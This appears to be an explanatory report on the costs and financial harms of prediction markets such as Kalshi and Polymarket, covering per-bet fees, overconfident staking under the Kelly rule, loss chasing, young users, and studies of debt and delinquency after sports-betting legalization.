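Site A charges the least per dollar bet, but its customers lose by far the most in total because they bet so often. Site B charges the most per dollar bet, although half its customers win. Site C has the most losing customers because it sells longshots, but its customers lose the least in total.

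Loss per dollar is the best measure for someone who has already decided how much to bet and only wants the cheapest site. Total loss matters more to someone who might bet more after switching, especially if they could end up in debt. The share of users who lose money is a poor way to compare costs, as sites B and C show.

### Skilled bettors on the other side

Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who win too consistently. Exchanges generally let them keep trading, which is a clear advantage for skilled bettors. Ordinary bettors benefit less and may end up trading against the skilled ones.

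Competition among professional market makers can narrow the spread on Kalshi, so betting there isn't necessarily more expensive than at a sportsbook. But ordinary users who post offers face adverse selection, the risk that better-informed traders will accept them. Sportsbook customers avoid this risk because the bookmaker posts the odds.

Parlays give professionals another advantage. Citizens says the quoting system lets market makers identify the people requesting a price, so they can avoid skilled customers and trade with casual ones. If so, these professionals can turn away good parlay bettors on Kalshi much as sportsbooks do.

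Some of those professionals may work for a sportsbook company. Predicted reports that Flutter, which owns the sportsbook FanDuel, began testing market making on another company's prediction exchange in April 2026. The Roosevelt Institute says that Kalshi's customers might also be trading against Kalshi's own trading arm, Kalshi Trading.

### Access to Kalshi's trading data

The Roosevelt Institute and Sportico both used detailed tables published by Dune, Kalshi's official data partner. Dune closed public access to the tables on 15 May 2026, two days after Sportico published its analysis of parlay losses, and later put the data behind a $40,000 paywall. Dune denies that the article prompted the closure and says it had prepared the change beforehand.

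Kalshi still offers trading data through its own public interface, but the Roosevelt Institute found the files too large for programs on a regular computer to handle. Researchers with enough computing power can calculate takers' combined losses, as Gambling Insider did for July's parlays. Even the original Dune tables did not show how individual customers performed. Kalshi has that information, but when asked for an alternative to the Citizens figures, a spokesperson said only that losses vary between 1% and 7%, according to Hello Rookie.

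## Borrowing, overconfidence and bets that are too large

*79% of prediction-market users have lost money*, a September Scripps News story by Hanford-Ostmann and Firfer (2026), describes a survey in which 79% of users said they had lost money in the past year. More than half said they had used a credit card, a personal loan or other borrowed money to bet.

A website that recommends credit cards to people with poor credit ran the survey. It questioned 1,000 US adults from an online panel and didn't weight their answers to match the population. Only 15% had ever used a prediction market, so the results for users come from about 150 people and have a margin of error of eight percentage points.

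The 79% figure doesn't show how many users lost money overall. Someone who lost $20 on one contract and made $300 on another could truthfully report having lost money. But anyone who makes ten even-chance bets is almost certain to lose at least one, so many of the 21% who reported no losses were probably thinking of their overall result. Trading records are a better guide, and they show that about 69% of Polymarket accounts lost money over three years. In the survey, 27% of users said they had lost more than $500, and 9% more than $1,000.

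The borrowing figure probably includes people who deposited money with a credit card and paid the bill in full, so it doesn't mean that half of users are in debt. Among those who had borrowed, 88% reported losses, compared with 69% of the others. Borrowing may not have caused the difference, because frequent bettors have more chances to lose and more reason to borrow.

Losing borrowed money costs more than losing savings. Someone who loses $500 charged to a credit card at 22% annual interest, and repays $25 a month, will clear the debt in about two years and pay about $128 in interest.

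### How much to stake

A trader who bets too much at a time can lose most of their money even if every bet is profitable on average. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and has a 55% chance of paying out $1. Ignoring fees, each dollar staked on such contracts returns $1.10 on average. But a trader who stakes all their money on each one will go broke at the first loss, which comes after about two bets on average.

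In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. For a contract at price P with a chance p of paying out, the Kelly rule is:

share of funds to stake = (p − P) / (1 − P)

With a price of 50 cents and a chance of 55%, the right stake is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10% of the trader's funds.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance. A trader who believes it is 65% will stake 30%. Each win then multiplies their funds by 1.3 and each loss multiplies them by 0.7. In a typical run of 100 bets, 55 win and 45 lose:

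1.3⁵⁵ × 0.7⁴⁵ ≈ 0.198

The trader is left with about a fifth of their money, having lost about 1.6% per bet. They were right that the contracts were underpriced but overestimated by how much. Gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out, so one 30% gain and one 30% loss leave the trader down 9%.

The next table shows the results of different stakes for someone who starts with $1,000 and makes 100 of these bets.

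| Stake on each bet | Typical final amount | Average final amount | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,455 | $1,647 | 76% |
| 10% | $1,650 | $2,705 | 69% |
| 20% | $986 | $7,245 | 46% |
| 30% | $198 | $19,219 | 31% |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky traders become rich. Most people who stake 30% lose money.

Many people who use the Kelly rule stake only half of what it recommends, in case their estimates are wrong. By doing this, the overconfident trader would stake 15% and typically finish with about $1,450 instead of $198. But someone whose estimates are no better than the market's should stake nothing. If the true chance is 50%, staking 10% on each contract typically turns $1,000 into about $605 after 100 bets, even without fees.

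Related bets also need smaller stakes. A trader who puts 10% of their funds on the same party in each of five close Senate races could lose half their money in one night.

### Overconfidence

In a Siena College poll from early 2025, 90% of online sports bettors aged 18 to 34 thought they could make money by gambling, though some may have meant only that a profit was possible (Pempus, *Riskier Gambling Linked To ‘Giving Up’ On Home Ownership*). Jason Kotter, a finance professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), says that over six months or more, "only a tiny fraction of people do better than break even" (BYU, *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*). Kotter thinks that following a sport closely leads people to believe they know something that market prices don't already reflect.

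There is less evidence on prediction-market users themselves. In a poll by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) and the polling company Ipsos, 41% of users said their main reason for trading was to make money, and half said it was entertainment (AIBM's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026)). In the September survey, 53% said they had started trading to earn extra income or because they were struggling financially. The AIBM poll included only 96 users, so its figures are imprecise, but both surveys suggest that a large share of users hope to profit.

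Calling a contract an investment may encourage that hope. Gioino (2026) reports that Bank of America Institute research found people in every generation considered prediction-market contracts more like investments than sports bets are. AIBM found that 61% of Americans think these contracts are closer to gambling and only 8% think they are closer to investing. The two findings are compatible, because a person can regard both products as gambling and still think one is more like an investment.

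Using trading records, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the least experienced Polymarket wallets lost about 38% on longshots and that even the most experienced lost about 22%. Some of that difference may come from bad traders quitting rather than from traders learning. The losses don't prove overconfidence, because some people buy longshots for fun.

### Loss chasing

Loss chasing means betting more to win back money already lost. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, cites research showing that sports betting can become addictive and lead people to bet more than they intended.

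Someone who chases losses might bet $10 at even odds and double the stake after every loss. Any win recovers all the earlier losses plus $10, so the method seems to work for a while. But seven losses in a row cost $1,270, and the chance of such a run in 200 bets is about 54%.

Direct evidence from prediction markets consists mostly of individual stories. An 18-year-old who lost more than $2,000 told Fortune (2026) that it was "a very expensive lesson". Another young man told a reporter that he "had almost $4,600 at one point but squandered that" (CBS News' *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money*). These stories show that serious losses happen, but not how often they happen or whether chasing earlier losses caused them.

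Researchers could test whether Polymarket users chase losses by checking its public ledger for wallets that raise their stakes after a loss. Some users trade fast enough to chase losses within a day. In the six weeks that Pew Research Center studied, the typical user who focused on crypto made 59 trades on five active days, compared with 13 trades on seven days for the typical politics trader. But automated strategies can also produce a high trading rate.

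### Young men

Survey estimates of how many people use prediction markets vary widely, but they consistently show that men use them more than women. In one poll of likely voters, 46% of men and 31% of women said they had used them (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026, *Prediction markets*). Both figures are far higher than the 15% of adults in the September survey, which suggests that respondents or pollsters define prediction markets differently.

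Survey questions that name an exchange are probably more reliable. The AIBM poll found that 3% of adults had used Kalshi in the past six months, compared with 7% of men aged 18 to 24 and 8% of men 25 to 34 (FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*). CBS News reports that about three-quarters of Kalshi's users are men and six in ten are between 18 and 34.

Most states set the minimum age for sports betting at 21, but people can trade on Kalshi at 18. An 18-year-old usually has less money to lose and less experience managing it. Some young people may also take long shots because ordinary saving seems hopeless. Pempus describes a study by Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo, who found that renters who had given up on buying a home spent more and made riskier investments. Lee and Yoo studied crypto and stocks, but Yoo thinks the finding could plausibly extend to sports betting.

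### Household finances after states legalized sports betting

The best evidence on what betting does to household finances comes from online sportsbooks, which are similar to prediction markets but not the same. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting in 2018, and states then legalized it at different times. Economists can therefore compare changes in people's finances in states that had legalized it with changes over the same period in states that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that finances in both groups of states would have changed similarly without legalization.

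*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2026) used bank and card records to study investment and debt. Betting reduced savings. It did not replace other gambling or spending, as the researchers had expected it to. In the published version, which covers 184,000 households, net investment in brokerage accounts fell by 20% after legalization, and the heaviest bettors cut their investment deposits by more than half. BYU reports that for each dollar deposited in a betting app, about 20 cents less went into long-term savings.

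That estimate has changed a lot. Baker and colleagues estimated in a January 2025 presentation that each dollar of betting reduced investment by about a dollar, and Semafor was still quoting just over two dollars in July 2026. The newest estimate is the most believable because bettors get much of their money back. Gioino reports that Bank of America customers got back 75 cents per dollar wagered. Since the bank tracked payments to and from betting platforms, this probably means that customers withdrew 75 cents for every dollar they deposited. A net loss of 25 cents could easily reduce savings by 20 cents, but it is harder to see why it would reduce them by a dollar or two.

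The harm was greatest among frequent bettors and households with low savings. An earlier version of the study by Baker and colleagues found that financially constrained households also built up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

**Missed payments.** Goss and Mangrum studied credit reports and card spending by county. They compared counties in states where betting was legal with counties at least 60 miles from any such state, because people who live near a border can cross it to bet. They counted people as delinquent if those people were at least 90 days behind on a debt.

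| Outcome | Before legalization | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook deposits per person, each quarter | $2.50 | $46 |
| Share of people betting online | 0.6% | 3.1 points |
| Delinquent on any debt | 10.7% | 0.3 points |
| Delinquent on a credit card, under 40 | about 13% | 1.0 point |
| Delinquent on an auto loan, under 40 | about 10% | 0.55 points |

The overall increase in delinquency is small because few people took up betting. If the whole increase came from the 3.1% who did, their delinquency rate rose by about 10 percentage points (0.31 / 0.031). Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes this as roughly double the baseline rate.

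That 10-point figure is much less certain than the 0.3-point increase. Calculating it requires assuming that legalization affected people's credit only by leading them to bet, and that the new bettors weren't already heading for financial trouble. In counties just outside legal states, betting rose by only 0.44 points but delinquency rose by 0.18 points. The same calculation there would give a 41-point increase in delinquency among the new bettors, which is hard to believe. Something besides betting may have raised delinquency in those counties, or the estimates may be imprecise.

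In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio also compared states before and after legalization. They found that legal sports betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, and that online betting lowered them more. Bankruptcies, debts in collection and missed payments on credit cards and auto loans increased.

In their 2024 draft, they estimated that the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by up to 25% to 30% about four years after states allowed online betting, according to Front Office Sports. They later revised the paper, so this estimate may have changed. Bankruptcy is also rare. If two people in 1,000 would otherwise file in a year, a 30% increase means less than one extra bankruptcy per 1,000 people that year.

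Together, these studies give good reason to think that easy online betting harms a minority of households, though the size of the harm is uncertain. They are especially relevant to states without legal online sportsbooks, where Kalshi gives people a new way to bet on sports. Gerlacher and Cohen cite one estimate that about 69% of sports trading on prediction markets comes from those states, and another of around 50%.

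Prediction markets could do less harm than sportsbooks because some of their bets cost less, or they could do more harm because younger people can use them. Researchers can't easily repeat the same comparison between states, since Kalshi became available nationwide instead of state by state.

### Small losses, entertainment and insurance

Most people who lose money on prediction markets don't lose much. In Pew's six-week sample, more than half of the losing accounts were down by less than $100.

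A person who pays $20 to make a game more exciting may get what they wanted, but a study that counts only money will record the $20 as a loss, just as it would a movie ticket. Baker and colleagues' results partly weaken this comparison, because the households they studied seemed to pay for betting out of savings instead of cutting back on other entertainment. But a small reduction in savings isn't necessarily a mistake if the household can afford it.

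Some people also use contracts as insurance. Suppose a café owner near a government office expects to lose $1,000 if the government shuts down, and a contract on a shutdown costs 30 cents. Buying 1,000 contracts costs about $315, including about $15 in fees at Kalshi's standard rate. If the shutdown happens, the contracts pay $1,000, which covers the lost business. If it doesn't, the owner has spent about $315 on protection.

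Gerlacher and Cohen note that this insurance is imperfect because an event contract pays the same amount however serious the event is. A two-day shutdown might cost the café $200 and a two-month shutdown $8,000, but the contracts would pay $1,000 either way. Few sports bets provide any insurance, since most fans don't lose income when their team loses.

Small bets can also teach people how often they are wrong, though recording forecasts does this for free. Kalshi has claimed that 70% of visitors to its site only look at the odds, without trading.

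### Affordable spending and harm

The size of a loss doesn't show whether it was harmful. Suppose two people each lose $140 in six weeks. One had set aside $25 a week for betting and stopped when the money ran out. The other used a credit card, missed a utility payment and doubled their bets to win the money back. Their accounts would look the same in a study of profits and losses.

One sign that a bet is too large is that the money comes from rent, emergency savings or borrowing rather than an entertainment budget. Another is repeatedly raising the limit after losses. Erica Sandberg, a consumer finance expert at the website that ran the September survey, told Scripps News that betting for fun within a fixed budget of "play money" is fine, but that people who treat it as income will soon be in trouble.

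A trader can work out what betting has cost them by adding up their deposits over several months and subtracting their withdrawals and current balance. This is more reliable than remembering individual wins.

Limits work best when people set them before they start losing. A Kalshi spokesperson told Fortune that the exchange offers "self-exclusion and self-limits", much like a casino or sportsbook. In a survey for the National Council on Problem Gambling, 82% of Americans said such platforms should have to offer protections such as deposit limits and cooling-off periods (NCPG's *National Survey Finds Broad Public Support for Consumer Protections*). A deposit limit caps the damage from overconfidence and chasing losses, but only on one exchange, so someone who reaches the limit on Kalshi can still open an account elsewhere.
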